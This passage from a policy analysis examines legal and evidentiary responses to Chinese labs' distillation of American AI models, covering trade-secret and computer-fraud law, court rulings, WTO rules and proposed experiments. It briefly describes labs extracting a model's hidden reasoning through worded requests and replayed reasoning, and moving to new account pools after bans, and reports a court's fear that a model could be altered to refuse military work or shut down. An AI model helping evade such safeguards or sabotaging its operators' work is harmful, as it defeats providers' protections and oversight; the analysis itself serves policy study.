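Only the replay technique used by DeepSeek and Moonshot clearly meets Sokhansanj's condition. OpenAI has reported a similar effort, according to VOA, so the evidence no longer comes from a single company.

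Even if that condition is met, a lab would still have several defences. It could argue that Anthropic's protection was not reasonable, since a cleverly worded request defeated it. Anthropic could answer that the law requires reasonable measures, not perfect ones, and that it summarised and encoded the reasoning and banned the accounts it caught. But with Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a stronger protection that stops new accounts from editing what comes before Claude's reasoning, and a defence lawyer would ask why it had not done so sooner.

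The lab could also argue that it was reverse engineering a product by asking it questions. That defense would be good for a customer with an honest account but much weaker for a lab that lied about who it was, because misrepresentation is one of the improper means listed in the law.

It is also hard to say exactly what the secret is. Claude's working on one algebra problem, which the lab supplied, is worth almost nothing, but a million such workings are worth a lot. The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a competitor's software collected life insurance quotes in bulk from a public website. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that taking enough of the quotes could amount to taking the secret database behind them, even if each quote was public, and in 2024 it upheld a finding against the collectors. Sokhansanj objects that Compulife had a proprietary database,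 which has no counterpart in distillation. The objection is fair for ordinary answers. The comparison fits hidden reasoning better, since Anthropic withholds the text, but Claude writes each piece on request and nobody had compiled the collection before the lab did.

A court would probably let a claim about replayed reasoning go to trial and dismiss one about ordinary answers. The sanctions law also requires that the theft was significant and likely to cause a significant threat. Anthropic has not published how much hidden reasoning DeepSeek or Moonshot recovered, and the missing estimate of transfer weakens a case more under this test than under any other American one. Just Security, which wants strong action, advises against starting with this law because it stands on "less settled legal footing".

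The declaration that IAPS wants from Congress would remove the doubt about replayed reasoning, but it would also treat ordinary answers as secrets even though any customer can read them. A declaration limited to reasoning that a provider deliberately withholds would cover the worst conduct but not most distillation.

### Whether extraction is computer fraud

Sokhansanj and Just Security disagree about sanctions but agree that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits the conduct better than trade-secret law does. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or by exceeding authorised access. A case under the Act therefore doesn't depend on what a student model learned or whether the answers were secret.

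Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends partly on how the user gained access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that this was not a crime under the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he did so for a bad reason. Likewise, a customer with a genuine account who trains a rival model on the answers breaks the provider's terms but probably not the Act.

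Courts have treated getting around a block differently. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures had no authorisation to keep using Facebook after Facebook had sent it a letter telling it to stop and had blocked its internet addresses. Sokhansanj also cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who used other people's credentials to get past the login on a state website.

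Anthropic's report contains examples close to each. The stolen keys it describes belonged to real companies and resemble the credentials in *Cuomo*. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, much as Power Ventures carried on after the block. A new account opened under a false name and paid for with a valid card is harder to classify, because the user lied to get in but had not yet been told to stay out. Someone who buys transcripts hasn't accessed the provider's computer.

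The main difficulty is proving who did it, because resellers usually open the accounts and use the stolen cards. To convict a lab's engineer, prosecutors would need to show that the engineer knew the access was unauthorised. The closest link so far is to MiniMax, which according to Anthropic ran its own proxy service through a shell company and offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on it. Even there, Anthropic writes that the evidence "suggests" MiniMax set up the service to harvest answers, and a jury would need more than that. Anthropic's investigators would also have to explain their methods and error rate under cross-examination.

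Prosecutors have an easier case against resellers, because using stolen cards is fraud under older statutes that don't depend on *Van Buren*. Just Security points out that indictments of people in China would be hard to enforce. But a grand jury needs only probable cause to indict, and an indictment would set out evidence in more detail than any advisory has so far and make travel risky for the people it names.

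Just Security reports that Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies proposed in testimony in May 2025 that Congress "criminalize intentional distillation that violates terms of service". Prosecutors would then no longer have to prove unauthorised access. But a company could in effect change what counts as a crime by editing its terms, and academics such as the Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 might be criminals.

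### How courts treat predictions about security

The Pentagon lost the Xiaomi and WuXi cases over its evidence of what the companies were or had done. American courts have deferred much more to government predictions of what might happen.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned Americans who wanted to teach two designated terrorist organisations how to resolve disputes peacefully under international law. Congress had banned such help. The Supreme Court upheld the ban by six votes to three, although nobody could show that this teaching would lead to violence. The government had argued that the teaching would free the groups' resources for attacks and lend them legitimacy. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a government trying to prevent imminent harm is "not required to conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle".

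In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or stop operating it in the United States. The government feared that China could obtain data on some 170 million American users, which TikTok argued was unlikely. The Court accepted that legislators have to forecast events for which "complete empirical support may be unavailable", and found the government's inference sufficient because it was reasonable and supported by substantial evidence.

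The most recent example involves Anthropic, the main source of evidence on extraction, in an unrelated dispute. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime procurement, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

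On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing military work (myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He also cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing important operations to fail (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority did not require proof that this had happened.

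A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under a different law. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record as "slim" in its opening. Lin found that the government had wanted to punish the company for its criticism and had no "articulable basis" to believe it would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The majority in Washington said it did not dispute that ruling. Under the law before it, the question was what Anthropic does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not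 ruled by mid-November.

In all three cases the government won on a prediction based on facts that hardly anyone disputed. The organisations in *Holder* were on the official terrorist list, ByteDance is subject to Chinese law, and Anthropic agreed that it builds restrictions into Claude. For extraction, a government could expect judges to accept its forecast that better Chinese models will help hackers or the Chinese army, even without an estimate of the effect in months. It should expect much less deference on the claims it must prove first, that the accused lab ran the accounts and trained its models on the answers. Congress would also get more deference than an agency, since *Holder* and *TikTok* both concerned statutes.

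The drawback of this deference is that judges who accept a reasonable fear about Moonshot will also accept a mistaken one. The ruling against Anthropic shows that the method works equally well against an American company.

### Trade law

Export restrictions normally break the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), so a government that imposes them must rely on an exception. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include supplying a military establishment and a "war or other emergency in international relations". A parallel article covers services, such as renting out computing power.

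The United States has long maintained that each country judges for itself whether the security exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed and, if one did, would require only that the measure be a plausible response to it. In December 2022, another panel rejected the American argument that security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium, because excess steel production was not comparable in gravity to war.

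On that reasoning, a restriction that the United States justified only by fake accounts and lost revenue would probably fail, but it would have a better chance under the clause on military supply if the justification were the Chinese army's use of the models. A ruling would probably matter little in practice, however. China brought a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, but a losing government can block a ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeal body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019.

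The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health doesn't apply to AI, but it has an explicit rule for acting on incomplete evidence, which is also the problem with suspected extraction. Members must generally base their measures on scientific evidence. Where that evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a member to adopt a measure provisionally, based on the available information, but the member must seek the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable period.

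Panels have enforced these duties. To keep out a moth, Japan required foreign growers to test its fumigation treatment separately on each variety of a fruit. In 1999 the WTO ruled against the requirement, partly because Japan had neither looked for evidence that varieties differ nor reviewed the rule in the nearly four years since the agreement took effect. In a later case about apples, the WTO said the exception applies when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, not when doubts remain after a great deal of research.

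By that test extraction would qualify, since researchers have hardly begun to measure transfer. American law has no equivalent duty. An Entity List entry has no expiry date, and no rule requires officials to look for evidence that might clear the company. Emergency declarations lapse after a year unless the president renews them with a notice, and the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force.

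### Whether stronger measures should need stronger proof

Many people would accept that the proof a government needs should rise with the severity of what it does. The earlier break-even probability can test that idea once it is rewritten in terms of the loss from a false alarm, *F*, and the loss from a missed threat, *M*:

required probability = F / (F + M)

If it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer, as the old saying has it, then *F* is ten times *M* and the required probability is about 91 per cent, a fair approximation of "beyond a reasonable doubt". The proof required should rise with the severity of the measure, because a severe or irreversible measure raises *F*. A severe or irreversible threat raises *M* and so lowers the proof required.

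American law does a poor job of requiring more proof for more severe measures. Convicting a reseller's manager of card fraud affects one person and requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Blocking sanctions on Alibaba could disrupt thousands of businesses, yet they require far less proof. The standards differ because a conviction punishes past conduct, whereas sanctions are formally a way to prevent future harm, and judges don't think they are competent to second-guess decisions about that. The legal minimum is therefore no guide to how much evidence a government ought to have. If proof is to rise with the severity of a sanction, officials have to impose that requirement on themselves.

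The main objection to these standards of proof is that meeting them takes too long when a threat moves fast. VOA reports that Moonshot's major releases come roughly six months apart, so a government that took a year to build its case would be two models behind when it acted. If the models taught hacking, the harm would already have spread.

The record so far gives this objection little support, because a lack of proof is not what delayed Washington. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held back DeepSeek's approved listing to avoid friction with Beijing, and a lower standard of proof would not have sped up that decision. Evidence about conduct can also arrive quickly, as it did when Anthropic caught MiniMax in the middle of its campaign. Evidence about transfer takes many months, but the Entity List test does not require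 it.

Where speed is the problem, existing regulations let BIS act faster than a listing by notifying an individual exporter that it now needs a licence to supply a particular company. The notice can be oral, as long as a written one follows within two working days. BIS needs the same reasonable cause and specific facts as for a listing. Notifying the three or four suppliers that matter could stop a shipment this week, while the committee is still debating a public designation.

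In urgent cases, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on thin evidence, even without hearing the other side. The order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it, and keeping the restriction in place after that takes a hearing and a stronger case. BIS could probably put a similar time limit on a listing for extraction, since the regulation lets it set the terms of each entry. A listing that lapsed after six months unless the committee voted again would need only the evidence that exists now, and the burden of finding more would fall on the government.

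## Gathering the missing evidence and revising the measures

An expiry date requires officials to vote again, but they can do so without gathering new evidence. A committee that listed a lab because of 16 million exchanges could renew the listing six months later on the same evidence. To act provisionally, a government has to write down at the start what it believes, when it will check, and which findings would change its mind.

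### Stating the estimate in advance

The statement can be short. On the present evidence, it might say that extraction has shortened the American lead in general ability by one to six months, most likely about three, and that officials have low confidence in this estimate. It should also name the evidence behind the estimate, so that someone notices if part of that evidence turns out to be wrong. Sokhansanj's case for restraint relied partly on DeepSeek's low count of exchanges, and a government relying on the same count would have had to reconsider in September.

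Officials should state beforehand which findings will be decisive, because afterwards each side can read almost any result as support for its view. If a listed lab falls behind, supporters of the listing will say that it works. If the lab keeps pace, they will say that it must still be extracting capabilities and needs harsher treatment. Opponents can likewise treat either result as evidence against the listing.

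### Proposals for better evidence

Only the times for the two bills come from their texts. The others are judgements.

| Proposal | What it could show | Time needed | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiments at several model sizes | how much American answers add beyond free substitutes | one to three months for small models, six or more for large ones | the effect on models with trillions of parameters |
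| Study by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | whether distillation adds dangerous skills or removes safeguards | about six months | what a particular lab gained |
| Assessment under H.R. 8283 | who extracts, through whom, and how reliable detection is | 180 days after enactment, with a report to Congress 30 days later | transfer, unless agencies choose to estimate it |
| Definition under the AI Cyber Defense Act | which activity companies should count | up to 180 days to begin, no deadline to finish | everything about effects |
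| Pooled company records | total traffic, and whether a blocked lab has moved to another provider | weeks, once lawyers agree | what the lab did with the answers |
| Map of the reseller market | prices, capacity and locations | one to three months | which customers train models |

Controlled experiments come closest to measuring transfer. Outsiders can't retrain Kimi K3, but they can train other models. An experiment might start with open-weight models of 8 billion, 70 billion and 400 billion parameters and make three copies of each. One would train on its own best answers, another on answers from the strongest open-weight model, and the last on the same number of tokens from Claude or GPT. The performance gap between the last two matters most, because a lab that lost access to Claude would turn to the best substitute.

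Researchers already use controls like this. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) examined whether a teacher that had trained on test questions passed that advantage to its students. The researchers repeated the students' training with a version of the teacher from before it saw the questions. If a student improved by the same amount both times, they attributed the gain to distillation in general.

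Another design could test Anthropic's claim that dangerous skills spill over from harmless exchanges. *ReAD* (2026) trained a student model towards one skill at a time, with budgets such as 20, 80 and 150 million tokens, then scored it on every skill in the study. The scores show how much training in one skill improves each of the others. Anthropic's claim still lacks numbers that outsiders can check, and adding hacking and biology tests to this design would provide them.

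Such work is limited by its small scale. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used four pairs of Qwen3 models, and its largest student had 8 billion parameters. The researchers lacked the hardware to retrain the two larger students fully and had only 120 training examples for programming. Zhipu's planned GLM-5.5 is about 375 times the size of that largest student, so the experiment needs students of several sizes. If the benefit of Claude's answers shrinks steadily as students grow, it is probably small for the biggest Chinese models. If it stays about the same, the upper half of the one-to-six-month range becomes more believable.

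Cost is a minor obstacle for the smaller runs. The 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek reportedly used to train its small models would cost about $200,000 at Fable 5's list price. The experimenters would also need permission from the teacher model's owner, whose terms may forbid this kind of training. Anthropic has good reason to give it, but it shouldn't choose the tests.

CAISI could run these experiments itself. Sokhansanj wants it to study which kinds of access to a model matter most, as well as dangerous skills, safeguards and substitutes. The answer on access would be useful immediately, because if Claude's grades help a student model more than Claude's reasoning does, a company that hides the reasoning is protecting the less valuable output. Sokhansanj sets no deadline, but six months seems a reasonable limit, since a longer study would describe models that their developers had already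 replaced.

#### What the two bills would add

Just Security notes that most of H.R. 8283 concerns assessment. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, agencies must estimate how many attacks labs attempted over two years and identify any government bodies that helped them. They must also assess the strengths and weaknesses of different ways of detecting extraction. That assessment could produce the error rate that Anthropic has never published.

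Agencies would also have to assess the economic and security consequences, but the bill doesn't require them to estimate how much any model improved, so they could fill that part of the report by repeating the companies' counts. Adding a sentence that requires an estimate of the improvement in months, with a range, would make the bill much more useful.

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the assessment would be due on 30 June and the report on 30 July. A later version, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), assigns the assessment to the Commerce Department instead of the State Department and keeps the deadlines. Bills that haven't passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, so somebody would have to introduce this one again in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues'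 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The unanimous committee vote in April suggests that somebody will reintroduce it.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two House members introduced in October, faces the same calendar. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with industry to define a distillation attack. MeriTalk reports that NIST would have 180 days to begin these talks and, once it had settled the standards, a year to publish them, but it would have no deadline for settling them.

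The definition of an attack determines which incidents companies count. According to Axios, the administration separates ordinary distillation from industrial-scale theft, but many cases fall in between. SenseTime bought other people's transcripts, and Moonshot forwarded its own customers' questions. Colville notes in *Moonshot, Revisited* that people openly publish datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and advertise them as Fable 5 outputs for distillation. Until companies agree on whether each of these is an attack, nobody can add Google's count to Anthropic's. A careless definition could also deter honest researchers, a risk the Center for Data Innovation (2026) wants Congress to remove from H.R. 8283.

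#### Company records and the reseller market

By pooling records, companies could see whether a lab that disappears from one service has turned up on another. CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts, so that companies can find matches without showing each other the text. The idea comes from a forum that technology companies use to remove terrorist material. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters one word, so the companies would need a kind that gives similar codes to similar prompts.

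The pool should include services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests on to many different models. To the company that runs the model, a Chinese lab's request through OpenRouter looks like any other OpenRouter request. OpenRouter has the record that would identify the lab but no duty to share it. The Stored Communications Act also limits what providers may disclose about their customers. CNAS notes that the act has an exception for protecting a provider's own property, but that it is unclear whether this covers sharing across an industry. Guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could settle much of the legal uncertainty without a new law.

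Researchers can map the resellers from public information. CNAS scanned the internet for two Chinese programs that many resellers use and found a disproportionate number of installations in Hong Kong and Singapore. It also reports that the leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites has made more than 50,000 sales. A monthly survey of this kind would be an independent check on the companies' defences. If Anthropic has cut extraction by 90 per cent or more, the price of resold Claude access should rise. The price would also rise if more Chinese programmers wanted Claude, so it is only a rough guide.

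Lawsuits could uncover evidence that scanning would miss. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models, naming defendants in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. A court can order the companies that hosted such a service, or handled its payments, to hand over their records.

### What the delays of late 2026 show

American companies tightened their defences in the second half of 2026, and on 19 November the government restricted rented chips. Within days there were signs of trouble in China. Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and one person told Reuters that the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A German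 version of the story, Reuters' *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*, omits that condition and reports that Moonshot expects to release one model a year instead of two. The sources in the longer story made only the conditional claim, and Moonshot hasn't lost all its access.

According to VOA, Kyle Chan thinks blocking extraction takes effect sooner than limiting computing power. His view can help interpret such reports. If he is right, updates to existing models should be delayed first and flagship models later.

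So far the opposite has happened. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, DeepSeek released an upgraded V4.1-Flash, and Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, while the model that slipped, GLM-5.5, is a flagship. This doesn't refute Chan, because the blocking may not have worked yet. Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) relays a report by The Information that both companies relied heavily on an OpenAI model's answers for their October releases. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), a person familiar with Moonshot said a month later that safeguards had slowed the company's work and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models. The updates due in early 2027 will be a fairer test.

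The chip rule can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 missed November, since it took effect more than halfway through the month. It is a better explanation for any further slip into 2027. One source blamed the original delay partly on defences against distillation, but labs also miss dates for ordinary reasons. eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles* reports that DeepSeek's R2 missed its planned May 2025 release because the company couldn't complete a successful training run on Huawei's chips. Constantin reports that Zhipu has partly opened a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, so Zhipu may have had similar trouble.

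A little arithmetic shows how much the overlap between the two measures costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab misses a release date 40 per cent of the time if extraction matters little, and 60 per cent of the time if extraction matters much and companies are blocking it. A government that starts with a 40 per cent probability that extraction matters much should then raise it after one missed date to:

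0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 50 per cent

Now suppose the chip rule makes delays common anyway, so that the two figures are 70 and 80 per cent. The same missed date then raises the probability only to:

0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 43 per cent

The delay is worth ten points of probability if blocking acts alone and about three if the chip rule acts too.

### Comparing labs to separate the two measures

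The measures affect some labs more than others, so the labs can be compared. Moonshot and Alibaba extracted capabilities on a large scale and depend heavily on rented chips abroad, so both measures affect them. DeepSeek also extracted capabilities but has been building systems with Huawei, so blocking should affect it more than the chip rule does. ByteDance has reportedly stopped distilling other firms' models, so if its progress slowed after the chip rule, that would suggest the rule was the cause, to the extent that ByteDance trains its models abroad. No well-known Chinese lab clearly escapes both measures.

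Suppose the average delays, again invented, turn out like this:

| | Loses extracted answers | Never extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Loses rented chips | 6 months | 3 months |
| Keeps its chips | 2 months | 1 month |

Labs that lose neither chips nor answers still slip by a month. Blocking alone adds one month and the chip rule alone adds two, so a lab that faces both would slip by four months if the effects simply added up, but it slips by six. The extra two months would come from losing both at once, and there is good reason to expect something like this. Chan testified to Congress in April that distillation is one of the ways Chinese labs improve their models when they are short of computing power, so a lab that loses answers along with chips also loses a way to make up for the missing chips.

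In practice each cell would hold one or two labs, and a single accident like the one with R2 could dominate the result. Analysts should compare several releases and consider each model's capability as well as its release date, since a lab can release a weaker model on schedule. Labs also adapt. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times its size. Chan expects labs that have already moved to Chinese hardware to have a head start, which would make them look less affected for a reason unrelated to extraction.

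The Commerce Department will decide case by case which overseas data centres may keep serving Chinese customers after the February deadline, so Moonshot may lose some sites then and keep others until summer. Officials can learn a little by recording when Moonshot loses each site and checking whether its slowdowns follow.

### Signs of a false alarm and of a missed threat

| Sign | What it suggests | Rival explanation | How to tell them apart |
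|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked labs keep pace for two releases | false alarm | they moved to another provider or used published datasets | pooled records from all providers, resale prices |
| Open-weight teachers work as well as Claude in experiments | false alarm | the students were too small to need a better teacher | repeat with larger students |
| A lab improves sharply in the skills it asked about | missed threat | it spent its own computing power on skills that customers want, or found a better design | compare with equally valuable skills it didn't ask about |
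| Attackers use a distilled model in real intrusions | missed threat | an older open-weight model would have served them as well | give both models the same hacking tasks |

A suspected lab's ability to keep pace is evidence of a false alarm only if the lab really was cut off. Because Moonshot reportedly moved to Google and Meta, a strong Kimi K4 in 2027 wouldn't prove that extraction never mattered. It would be much better evidence if all the large American providers had recorded a collapse in Moonshot's traffic six months before its release.

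Sharp gains are just as easy to misread. White House officials said that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, but Colville reports that Ryan Greenblatt's tests suggested the data came from an older Claude model instead. After meeting three of Moonshot's senior researchers in April, Colville doubted that they were unable to innovate on their own, but warned that the lab was on a charm offensive and that an hour's meeting could not settle the question.

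Comparing skills would be more informative. Suppose a lab asked Claude thousands of questions about hacking and none about accounting, though customers pay for both. If the lab's gap behind the best American model shrinks from nine months to three in hacking but stays at eight in accounting, extraction is a good explanation. If both gaps shrink to five months, the lab has probably just become better at building models.

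### Why controls outlast their reasons

Officials will be blamed for lifting a control shortly before an attack, but they probably won't be blamed for keeping a useless one for ten years, because its costs are spread over many companies and nobody can see the sales they didn't make. Taking a company off the Entity List also requires a unanimous vote, which makes removal even less likely.

H.R. 8283 would have the same bias. It would require yearly updates to Congress for three years on additional attackers, but not on earlier findings that turned out to be wrong. The public list would cover labs that had extracted capabilities in the past year, so a lab that stopped might drop off, but the bill has no procedure for removing it. The bill also sets no expiry date for the blocking sanctions and no test for lifting them.

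Markets also adapt to a control until lifting it restores little of the lost business. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for the 1998 satellite law writes that it led foreign manufacturers to build supply chains without American parts. He opposes the chip bills now in Congress and reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Demand for AI chips has grown so fast that the controls can't explain all of that increase, but any review of a chip control should still track Huawei's shipments.

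Expiry dates also have drawbacks. A lab may wait out a six-month listing, and suppliers find it hard to plan around one. Useful laws can lapse too. Sokhansanj noted in July that Congress had extended the antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats only until 30 September while it debated a longer renewal. Companies won't build a shared database if their legal protection may end within months, so expiry dates suit penalties much better than protections for sharing evidence.

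### A sample review clause

The clause below is for an imaginary lab that the Commerce Department lists on 1 February 2027 for extracting hacking skills. The thresholds are illustrative.

1. The committee estimates that extraction has shortened the American lead by one to six months, most likely three, with low confidence. It is acting because the lab deliberately sought hacking skills.
2. By 1 May 2027 the department will publish totals from pooled company records and the first results of controlled experiments.
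3. The committee will consider blocking sanctions within 30 days if two American companies independently trace a million or more exchanges to the lab in any 30 days after the listing. It will do the same if CAISI finds that the lab's newest model is at least three months closer to the American frontier in hacking than in general ability.
4. The committee will lift the listing if the companies trace fewer than 100,000 exchanges to the lab over six months, including transcripts it bought from others.
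5. The committee will also lift it if experiments at three model sizes find that American answers add less than one month beyond the best open-weight substitute, and CAISI finds no unusual gain in hacking.
6. The listing ends on 1 August 2027 unless a majority of the committee votes to renew it and publishes its reasons. The committee may renew it only once without new evidence.

At its average rate last summer, Moonshot would have reached a million exchanges in four days, while a university project would probably never reach that number. Requiring two companies to agree reduces the risk that one mistaken attribution triggers sanctions. Companies could still be tempted to find the traffic that hurts a competitor, so CAISI or another body without a commercial stake should check their counts.

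Points 4 and 5 give different grounds for lifting the listing. A lab can earn removal by stopping, but the government also needs to be able to lift the listing if its own estimate was wrong, whatever the lab does. The low end of that estimate is one month. If the effective computing power behind leading models grows tenfold a year, one month is equivalent to about 21 per cent more computing power, a difference that experimenters can measure. Prosecutors could still pursue the lab if it went on using stolen cards.

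The last point reverses the usual default. A majority would have to vote to keep the lab on the list, and to explain why.
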